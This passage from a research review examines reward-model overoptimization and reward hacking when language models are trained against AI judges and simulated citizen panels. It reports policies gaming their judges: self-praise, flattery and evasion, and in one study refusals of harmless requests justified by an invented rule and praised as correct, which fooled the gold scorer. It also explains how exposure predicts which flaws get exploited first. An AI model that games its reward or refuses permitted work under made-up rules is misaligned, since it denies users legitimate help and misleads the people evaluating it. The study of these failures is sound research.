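Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, the KL penalty, by comparing reinforcement learning runs with different penalties. When the policy had moved the same distance from its starting point, runs with a stronger penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. The stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, as stopping the training sooner would have done. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds for panel simulators, developers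 who use a penalty will still need to know where real approval peaks.

A stopping point found with best-of-n selection is also a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which took far more KL divergence to reach the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

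### Training on preferences without a reward model

A developer can also skip the reward model and use a direct alignment algorithm, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Simulated panelists would choose the preferred answer in each pair. The policy would not be trained to raise a reward score, so a developer might hope to avoid overoptimization.

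Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that training directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, does not prevent overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven settings of the parameter that keeps the policy near its starting point. The gold score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

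The win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the constraint was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

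The usual measures of training progress did not reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between how accurately a model predicted the preferred answer and how good its summaries were. The policies still overoptimized when the researchers corrected the training objective for its tendency to favor long summaries. However, the preferences in the dataset did not come from GPT-4, so some of the decline may reflect a difference between its judgments and the preferences the policies learned from.

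The choice of stand-in can also hide overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human annotators with language models, compared three sources of preferences. With human preferences, as policies scored higher on the learned reward, they won more comparisons up to a point, then fewer. The same happened with simulated annotators whose judgments varied as human judgments do. With preferences from a simple GPT-4 prompt, the decline did not appear, and selecting the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than it did in the human data. The paper hypothesizes that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit.

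Citizens disagree about conscription more than annotators do about summaries, so an experiment that replaces citizens with one consistent model may show a later or smaller decline in the true score than training on a real panel's judgments would. Some decline can still appear, since the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though their gold scorer was perfectly consistent.

### A policy that also deceived the gold scorer

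Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-scorer design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold scorer was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which rated answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict these ratings. Some judges gave a rating immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold scorer's written reasoning. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

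Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum reward, but the gold scores of all of them eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, consistent with the 2022 result.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose together with the reward, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy was refusing harmless requests, claiming that a rule forbade them, and adding text that praised the refusal as correct. They found this strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold scorer kept rewarding it even after the researchers tried several times to warn against it in the instructions. The policy also won about 90% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the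 judge.

The proxy and the gold scorer shared an error, so their agreement showed only that the policy had found output that both scored highly. Gao and colleagues had expected the models of 2022 to be too weak to manipulate a judge, but a policy with 8 billion parameters was now doing so. An experiment that uses simulated panelists as both proxy and gold scorer could have the same problem, and miss failures that a real citizen would notice at once, such as a refusal in place of a requested essay.

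Liu and colleagues' results also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how it behaves when used as a reward. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold scorer before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold scorer | Gold score in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
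| Same, with rubrics written by the gold scorer | 89.7 | Rises, then collapses |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold scorer's examples | 86.0 | Stays low or declines |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold scorer | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold scorer | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to a collapse, and with a lower-agreement judge the policy obtained a high gold score by deception. Predicting held-out survey answers well is therefore only a preliminary test for a panel simulator.

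### Separating a known bias from quality

If the gold scorer may have unknown flaws, a researcher can instead build a known flaw into the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a form of training in which a model scores answers against a written list of criteria. Reward hacking is a common name for raising the reward by exploiting its errors. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked only whether the answer had one particular feature, such as praise for itself. The reward was

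$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trained on the sum, while the researchers recorded the two parts separately. They could then see at which step the policy started to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

The experiments tested four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. A policy with 4 billion parameters was trained on general instructions and, separately, on health questions. In six of the eight combinations of feature and training data, the reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

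The researchers suspected that a policy finds a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

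| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training rewards good answers and strengthens whatever else they contain. This is only a correlation across six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The policy never exploited the other two combinations, blessing phrases in instruction tasks and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrote them too rarely to discover the bonus.

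If a simulator overrated balanced-sounding prose, training would start to exploit that error early. Good answers about conscription often sound balanced, so training would at first reinforce the style and the substance together, and only later reinforce the style without the substance.

Once a policy had found a flaw, it exploited the flaw faster when the feature was easier to write. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, blessings and self-praise each, but only 66% of the time with the format. Use of the format also spread much more slowly than use of any other feature.

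Training with the bonus for self-praise made health answers worse on a separate test, HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The starting model scored 42.8. Training with the clean reward raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark judged by a model, such as Arena-Hard, could miss such harm. There, the policy that had learned self-praise from instruction tasks scored higher (10.5) than the policy trained on the clean reward (8.5). The clean score also comes from a model's judgment, so it may contain biases that nobody injected.

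Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that judges make without any interference. They trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models from different companies as the reference. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria the policy had newly received credit for that all three reference models rejected.

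With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors and so could be exploited more often, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim that the answer never stated.

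Even accurate scoring did not guarantee better answers. On the medical questions, the three reference models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized faults.

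A panel simulator has the same problem if its panelists predict ratings on a list of qualities, such as whether an answer mentions both sides. It could predict every rating correctly and still reward answers that citizens would like less overall. Asking real panelists for an overall judgment, as well as any ratings of separate qualities, would reveal where the ratings differ from what citizens prefer.

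### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Judges that score answers against rubrics or reference solutions err mostly by accepting answers they should reject, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty judges. False acceptances reward the policy for bad answers. A judge may have many such flaws, so a developer with limited access to a real panel needs to know which to check first.

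Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose to rank flaws by exposure. For a flawed pattern $f$ and a judge $j$, exposure per training step is

$$\text{Exposure}_{j,f} = N \cdot \hat{p}_f \cdot \text{FPR}_{j,f}$$

The propensity $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern. The false-positive rate $\text{FPR}_{j,f}$ is how often the judge accepts a wrong answer that shows the pattern. $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes in each step, 256 in this study. Multiplying exposure by $N$ gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training.

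The experiments used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges compared its answers with the correct solutions. A hidden rule-based checker supplied the true verdict, whereas the gold scorers in the other experiments were models. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known response patterns that contain no solution but that some judges accept.

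Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the policy matched any of these patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns in the examples used to prepare the policy for training. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This separates a pattern's propensity from its false-positive rate, because a pattern that easily fools the judge can be rare in one version and common in another.

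Before each run, the researchers measured every pattern's false-positive rate on 471 problems and its propensity in 4,000 answers per set of problems. They recorded the resulting exposures as predictions. The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 GRPO steps each. Of these runs, 33 had planted patterns and three were controls without them. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

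The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it had neither. The policy exploited no flaws in the three controls.

The false-positive rate worked better for the broader question of which patterns the policy would exploit at all. Exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, against 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. The judge's overall accuracy did worse than chance. One judge fine-tuned for checking answers was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one.

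Exposure also predicted the timing. In the main runs, the step $t$ at which exploitation began followed roughly

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

where $x$ is the exposure. The formula gives about 138 steps for an exposure of 2 and about 67 for an exposure of 4. A flawed pattern seems to need a fairly fixed number of rewards to take hold, and a pattern with twice the exposure collects them in half the time. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of the main runs, but longer training might give rarer patterns time to do so.

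Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the preparation examples, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited first, while the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs, and exploitation began in the first half of the predicted time window each time.

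In four more runs, the researchers repaired one flaw by rejecting its pattern outright. Exposure predicted the next pattern in three of the four. In the two runs where they blocked the originally exploited pattern, the policy exploited another flaw instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. A developer who repairs the flaw that a policy is exploiting may therefore gain little time if other flaws have similar exposure.

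#### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the starting policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. The 12 runs on easier problems, which it solved five to seven times, showed no exploitation, although some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4. The reason lies in how GRPO compares the answers in a group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer has the advantage

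$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If only one of the eight answers succeeds, its advantage is about 2.47. If six succeed, each receives only about 0.54. On a hard problem, a flawed answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only success in its group, which gives it a strong effect on training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted flawed answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, but the difference in advantage remained when they compared problems from one source.

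For a panel simulator, the counterpart of a hard problem may be a question on which the policy's ordinary answers rarely win simulated approval. Under a cross-group rule, the most divisive questions would fit, because few answers satisfy both camps. An answer that wrongly appears to satisfy both would stand out from the other answers in its group. This is an inference from the formula, and these experiments did not test political questions.

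#### Why another flaw can take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it stops being predictive once training has changed that policy. In six runs, a second pattern became established after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often.

At first, most answers in each group are ordinary attempts, and the pattern that earns rewards fastest grows first. Once that pattern fills most of the group, its acceptance rate becomes the group average that other patterns must exceed. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still sometimes produces it. In one run, the policy had already stopped producing a pattern that the judge accepted more often, so the first pattern remained.

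Suppose 5% of a policy's answers about conscription are bland evasions, and the simulator wrongly approves of 30% of these. Another 1% flatter the reader, and the simulator wrongly approves of 80% of those. With 256 answers per step, evasion has an exposure of 3.84 wrongly approved answers per step, and flattery has 2.05. Evasion should therefore spread first, although the simulator is wrong about flattery more often. If some flattery survives, it may later replace evasion, and a developer who stops checking after dealing with the evasions would miss it.

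The numbers in this example are invented, and simulated approval varies by degree, while the mathematics judges either accepted or rejected an answer. Stylistic flaws may also be more dangerous than Lyu and colleagues' patterns, because language models often write evasive or flattering prose but seldom answer a mathematics problem with text that contains no mathematics. A panel simulator's errors about common styles could therefore have high exposure without anyone planting them. The experiments cannot confirm this, since they used one small policy, one kind of task and patterns the researchers already knew.

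### Running the experiment with a real panel

The gold-scorer design can be applied to public panels if people provide the gold score. The developer first divides the panelists into two groups with similar composition and views, then trains the simulator on one group's judgments and uses nothing from the other group to build it. Next, the developer trains the policy against the simulator, saving copies of the policy at several distances from the starting model.

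The second group judges answers from each saved copy and from the starting model, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The questions should not have been used to train either the simulator or the policy. Plotting real approval against simulated approval then shows whether and where the two diverge. The developer needs these results for each camp as well as for the whole panel.

Judgments that the developer collected and set aside before training cannot replace this step, because they concern only the old answers.

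A cheaper preliminary version still uses a model as the gold scorer. The developer trains a strong simulator on all available panel judgments to serve as the gold scorer, trains a weaker one on a small part of them, and optimizes against the weaker one. This can show how much damage a shortage of data causes. It would not detect errors that both simulators inherit from the same underlying language model. The gold scorer of Liu and colleagues came to reward refusals through such an inherited error.

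Before running either version, the developer could do an exposure check by listing suspicious patterns, such as evasion, flattery or invented consensus, and counting how often the starting policy produces them. Real panelists would judge a few hundred examples of each pattern to measure how often the simulator approves answers that they reject. Because this check can only cover patterns that someone has thought of, the developer also needs the panel to judge a random sample of the trained policy's answers.

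The full experiment is affordable if the expected drop in approval is not too small. To detect a fall from 60% to 55% between two saved copies, with an 80% chance of finding it and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 1,530 independent judgments per copy, or roughly 15,300 for ten copies. At about $1 per judgment, the low end of Lambert's estimate, that would cost around $15,300. Detecting a two-point fall would require about six times as many judgments. Several judgments by the same person, or of the same answer, are not independent, so a real study would need more than this.

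## Comparisons of simulated people with real people

Before training against a panel simulator, a developer can give simulated and real people the same task and compare the results. Researchers have done this with surveys, annotation tasks, conversations, purchases and clicks. None of the comparisons below involved optimizing a policy against the simulated people, and in most of them the task was not judging a model's answers. But they show which kinds of text simulated people misjudge, and whether they judge it too kindly or too harshly. The direction of the error matters because training exploits only errors that raise the score.

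### Stereotyped groups

A persona prompt can produce a caricature of a group instead of a plausible member. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a test for this with two criteria, individuation and exaggeration. *Shachi* (2025), which repeated the test, describes individuation as whether a persona's text differs recognizably from a default persona's, and exaggeration as how far the text amplifies features typical of the persona and the topic. GPT-4's simulations were highly prone to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalized groups, or when they covered general, uncontroversial topics. A question about a specific dispute such as conscription may therefore carry less risk than a vague question about community.

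In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether models simulating members of a group answer more like real members or like outsiders imagining them. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered questions in their own words, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and the models answered in the persona of a member. The researchers used six measures of similarity to compare the models' text with both sets of human answers.

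On a question about what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people, and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to outsiders to the training text, which seldom records who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the author may well be an outsider. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a typical name made the answers more like those of members, but did not eliminate the difference.

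The effect disappeared when the models judged whether a phrase was toxic, because their answers barely changed with the persona. Judging text is closer to a panelist's work than writing about one's life, so this result is reassuring. However, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested newer models on similar tasks and found that demographic profiles distorted their judgments. It used 43,402 ratings by 971 annotators, who had scored the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of online comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. The researchers gave 23 open models the same texts, with and without a profile of the annotators' group.

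They compared whole distributions of ratings using the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. For one comment in the data, all four men chose the second or third point on the scale. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups' average ratings are the same, but the earth mover's distance between them is a full step on the scale.

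For models tuned to follow instructions, such as chatbots, adding a profile made almost no difference on average to how closely their ratings matched people's. The ratings moved closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models were no better at using the profiles. In models without instruction tuning, profiles brought the ratings closer to those of every group.

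These errors made the simulated annotators harsher than real ones. Text that the simulator wrongly finds offensive would lower a model's score, so the model would learn to avoid remarks that real people accept. It would become less candid rather than gain much undeserved approval. Adding profiles usually raised the politeness ratings, but this mostly corrected a tendency to underrate politeness. It did not make the ratings follow real differences between groups more reliably.

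### Too little disagreement within groups

Real members of a demographic group disagree with each other far more than personas do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions and compared their answers with two national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas in a demographic group who supported a policy differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where two groups differed in the survey, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

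The researchers also gave the personas the original questionnaires, which asked for a first and second choice from a list of options. Two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region made the same two choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for real people matched in the same way. With no persona, the simulated answers differed from the survey results by an average of 41 points. Four demographic facts reduced the gap to 30 points, but a full written biography did no better, at 31.

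Flattening doesn't always bias approval in the same direction, but it can inflate approval of an answer that suits the typical persona. On family policy, every persona preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, while only 61% of survey respondents did. If personas and respondents approve of an answer only when it recommends the policy they prefer, an answer recommending flexible hours would have 100% simulated approval but 61% real approval.

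### A simulated panel beside a real deliberative poll

The same researchers then tested their agents against the 2017 South Korean deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from the records of real respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. In the main test, each agent received its respondent's demographic details and party but not the respondent's answer.

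Among real panelists who took a side, 57.0% initially favored resuming construction. The corresponding share of agents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and only one model came close to the panel. After the real panelists heard presentations and read study materials, support rose to 59.3%. After the agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, support instead fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. This step comes closest to what a panel simulator has to predict, because a balanced summary of a dispute is a typical chatbot answer.

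Three days of discussion left the real panel almost unchanged, at 59.2%. After three rounds of simulated discussion, most agents in all six models favored halting construction. The agents reached similar opinions when they wrote alone, without seeing others' arguments, so the discussion itself explained little of the change. The simulation lacked the real event's expert speakers and moderators. This makes the comparison of the discussion stage less exact, but it cannot explain the errors in the agents' initial opinions.

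The agents also reacted strongly to the supposed source of an argument. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the agent had written earlier, 81 to 93% switched sides. Fewer switched when the same argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. A policy might learn to exploit this weakness by presenting its case as the reader's own view, although the experiment used explicit source labels and did not test that wording.

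### Customers who stay interested

Simulated people also tend to be too cooperative. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) cites a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people playing customers, in which the simulators were excessively cooperative and made customer-service agents look more successful. Those people were acting out assigned goals and had no real decision to make, whereas Chen's own study used customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

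The data consists of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. In 793 of them, the parent paid. Chen cut off each of these conversations at the first payment, so that later talk about the service could not reveal the outcome. The main test used 374 conversations, at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, a simulator received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message.

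A separate model then classified both the real message and the simulated one by how close the customer seemed to a purchase: resistance (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The simulator's bias is the simulated customer's score minus the real customer's score. The average bias was +0.09 for people who eventually bought and +0.40 for those who did not.

For people who ultimately did not buy, 4.3% of the simulator's messages signaled a decision to buy, the same rate as in reality. But only 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones, and 40.1% showed deliberation, compared with 21.9%. In one case, the real parent replied only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. A simulator built on another company's model, DeepSeek, showed a similar pattern, so the error is not limited to one developer's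 models.

Chen also sorted 595 messages by what the agent had done just before. The table shows how often customers resisted or deliberated after the agent's five most common moves.

| Agent's last move | Resists: real | Resists: simulated | Deliberates: real | Deliberates: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Pitch | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
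| Push to close the sale | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Reply to an objection | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassurance | 40.3% | 29.9% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

After a pitch, real customers deliberated 45% of the time and simulated customers 75%, which shows that simulated customers react to an offer with far too much interest. This is the clearest result in the study and is very unlikely to be due to chance. After a push to close the sale, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated customers 10.7%, which Chen calls a halving. That difference is barely statistically significant. The gap was also 8.2 points after a neutral question, so the results don't show that simulated customers lose their resistance specifically under pressure.

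An agent trained on these reactions would learn to pitch more often. A panel simulator with the same weakness might overrate answers that recommend something warmly or invite the reader to continue. The comparison with panels is imperfect because a panelist rates an answer rather than considering a purchase. Also, a model assigned all the labels, and Chen notes that people in the customers' culture often refuse indirectly.

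### Pushback in ordinary conversations

Simulated users sometimes resist at least as much as real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used public records of ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. As in Chen's study, a simulator continued the real conversation. The main comparison covered 1,777 conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied.

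Real users doubted, disputed or rejected the assistant's message 20.5% of the time after the assistant challenged them and 8.2% of the time after it agreed with them. The main simulator, gpt-6-luna, did so 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it pushed back more than people did but did not react to whether the assistant agreed with the user. A simulated panelist with this fault would poorly predict how opponents of conscription receive an argument for it, because it would penalize an answer too little for disagreeing with the reader.

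The simulator's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. gpt-6-luna pushed back after 16% of the endorsements that another model judged correct and 58% of those it judged incorrect. Real users did so after 7% and 12%, respectively. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user attacked the position it was supposed to hold.

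This kind of simulator, used as a training reward, would penalize false answers that real people would let pass. The mismatch is still a simulator error, but it counteracts the panel's failure to catch falsehoods and does not reward a policy for writing them. The simulator offers no such protection on questions of value, where an answer may contain no factual mistake to detect.

Other simulators behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 43.4% of the time after a challenge and 23.6% after an endorsement. It objected about twice as often as real users did and reacted somewhat more strongly to disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected less often than people. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations and relied on a model to label the pushback. In one check with a different labeling model, the gap between gpt-6-luna and real users almost disappeared. Because simulators differ,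 a developer needs to test the one it plans to use.

Two attempts to fix gpt-6-luna had limited success. Showing it real replies from similar conversations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown restored much of that sensitivity. However, the same instruction also told it to pay attention to whether the assistant agreed, and that alone may explain the improvement.

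### Why accurate averages are not enough

Checking a simulator against population averages weights each kind of answer by how common it is in the test data. Training a model against the simulator then changes how common each kind is in the model's output. In an invented example, 90% of the test answers are plain, and the simulator scores them 2 points too low. The other 10% are warm pitches, which it scores 18 points too high, so the average error is zero. If training moves the model toward the overrated pitches until they make up 80% of its output, simulated approval exceeds real approval by 14 points, even though the simulator has not changed.

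Chen came close to producing such a simulator by telling it that customers could be uninterested, impatient or curt. The average bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04, so anyone checking only the average would have thought the instruction had worked. But the simulator was still slightly too keen when it played people who later left (+0.10), and it was now too reluctant when it played people who later paid (−0.19). Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

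This conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of the same contrast. Whether a customer pays depends partly on facts that neither the profile nor the conversation so far reveals. A simulator that reproduced the right mix of reactions at each point would therefore seem too keen compared with customers who later left and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The comparison by sales tactic avoids this problem because it groups conversations by what the agent has just written, not by what the customer does later. It is also more relevant to training, because a policy controls its text but not its readers' private circumstances.

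*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also shows the difference between averages and single judgments. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person had four conversations, including one on values and one on a controversial subject, and in each talked with four models at once without knowing which was which. The models were an ordinary Llama model, a version of it trained on the pooled ratings from the earlier study, a version trained to adapt to each participant, and a model given a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each of the 530 people in the same experiment.

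The simulated participants recovered real people's overall ranking of the models, but their individual judgments agreed with real people's far less than people agree with themselves. The simulated participants were also more alike than the real ones, chose different topics, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. Training a policy depends on the individual judgments, because an algorithm such as GRPO compares several answers to one prompt. A simulator that ranks models correctly may therefore still misjudge which of one model's answers people prefer.

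### What people click and what models expect them to click

Most of the simulators so far have been general-purpose models given a persona. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, measured how much training a model on records of real behavior helps. Their main data came from Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The test set contained 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates.

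When the researchers asked an open model with 8 billion parameters which headline it would click, it chose the more successful one in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. After training on the click records of earlier headlines, the same model was right in 86.5% of pairs, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters was right in 83.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, reached 72.1% without this training. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also without this training, reached only 71.2% even when shown the results for ten similar pairs.

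The untrained 8-billion-parameter model preferred headlines with a question mark, although they attracted fewer clicks than their rivals. A policy could easily exploit this error, and a writer optimizing headlines against the model would add question marks and lose readers. Opus 5.5 correctly expected question marks to reduce clicks, but gave this effect less than half the weight it had in readers' behavior. After training on clicks, models reproduced the effect almost exactly.

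Training on behavior helped with some predictions but not others. A prompted model that knew a reader's history predicted which news stories they would click about as well as the trained model did (38.6% against 38.1%). Predictions of how long people would watch a video stayed close to chance. But on 200 new short videos, the trained 8-billion-parameter model predicted likes per view with 78% accuracy, against 58% for a prompted Claude Sonnet, when both received the titles and text about the video frames.

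People often click on headlines they dislike, so clicks do not measure approval, and a panel simulator would need to be trained on the panel's own judgments. The results still support training on human responses over asking a general model to imagine a citizen's reaction, especially when the text itself determines how people react. They do not show that a trained simulator would stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it, because human editors wrote the test headlines.

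### Where simulated people are useful

The strongest favorable evidence concerns which objections people raise, not how many people approve. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that simulates public reactions to a planned change in a product or policy. The system reads documents about the change, creates personas for the people affected, and lets them post and reply to one another. For 16 past changes, the researchers could find what the public had said at the time.

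Four language models compared the simulated and real reactions, reading each one separately without being told which kind it was or how the case had ended. Depending on which model made the comparison, the simulation had anticipated 67, 80, 86 or 90% of the concerns that real people raised. Someone preparing a policy announcement could use the simulated concerns to find objections that their own team had missed. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests a similar use for its simulated debates.

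These percentages do not measure how many of the simulated concerns were false alarms. The researchers could not determine that because press reports and similar sources record only some of the public's concerns. Khedar and colleagues were also evaluating their own system on past events, which the models may have remembered. Given only the title of a decision, Claude Opus 4.8 identified what had happened in 84% of 50 cases. The simulation was less impressive at predicting whether the public would approve. It matched the overall direction of the reaction in 69 to 75% of the 16 cases, but always predicting opposition would have been right in 69%.

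When the full system had to recommend an action, it was too pessimistic. It proposed measures to soften the impact of the change in 62 to 80% of cases, but this was correct in only 20%. A reward with that bias would discourage acceptable answers. Augur and Chen's simulated customers erred in opposite directions, so models do not share a single tendency to please that a developer could subtract from every score.

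Simulated people can also predict some differences between groups. In the nuclear poll, when two real groups differed by more than five points, most models correctly identified the one that was more supportive of resuming construction. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which often got the direction of an effect right but were much less reliable about its size. This is good enough for screening drafts or choosing questions for a real panel. Training requires a more accurate simulator, because it repeatedly rewards small differences between similar answers.

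### Which flaws a policy would probably find first

For a policy to learn to exploit a flaw, the error has to raise simulated approval, enough panelists have to share it to change the combined score, and the policy has to write the triggering text often enough for training to reinforce it. The table uses these three criteria to rank the flaws above from most to least exploitable. The ranking is an inference from separate studies, because nobody has measured these flaws together in one panel simulator and then trained a policy against it.

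| Flaw | Does the error favor approval? | Do many panelists share it? | Does the policy readily write the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much interest in agreeable or inviting text | Yes | Probably; found with models from two companies | Yes |
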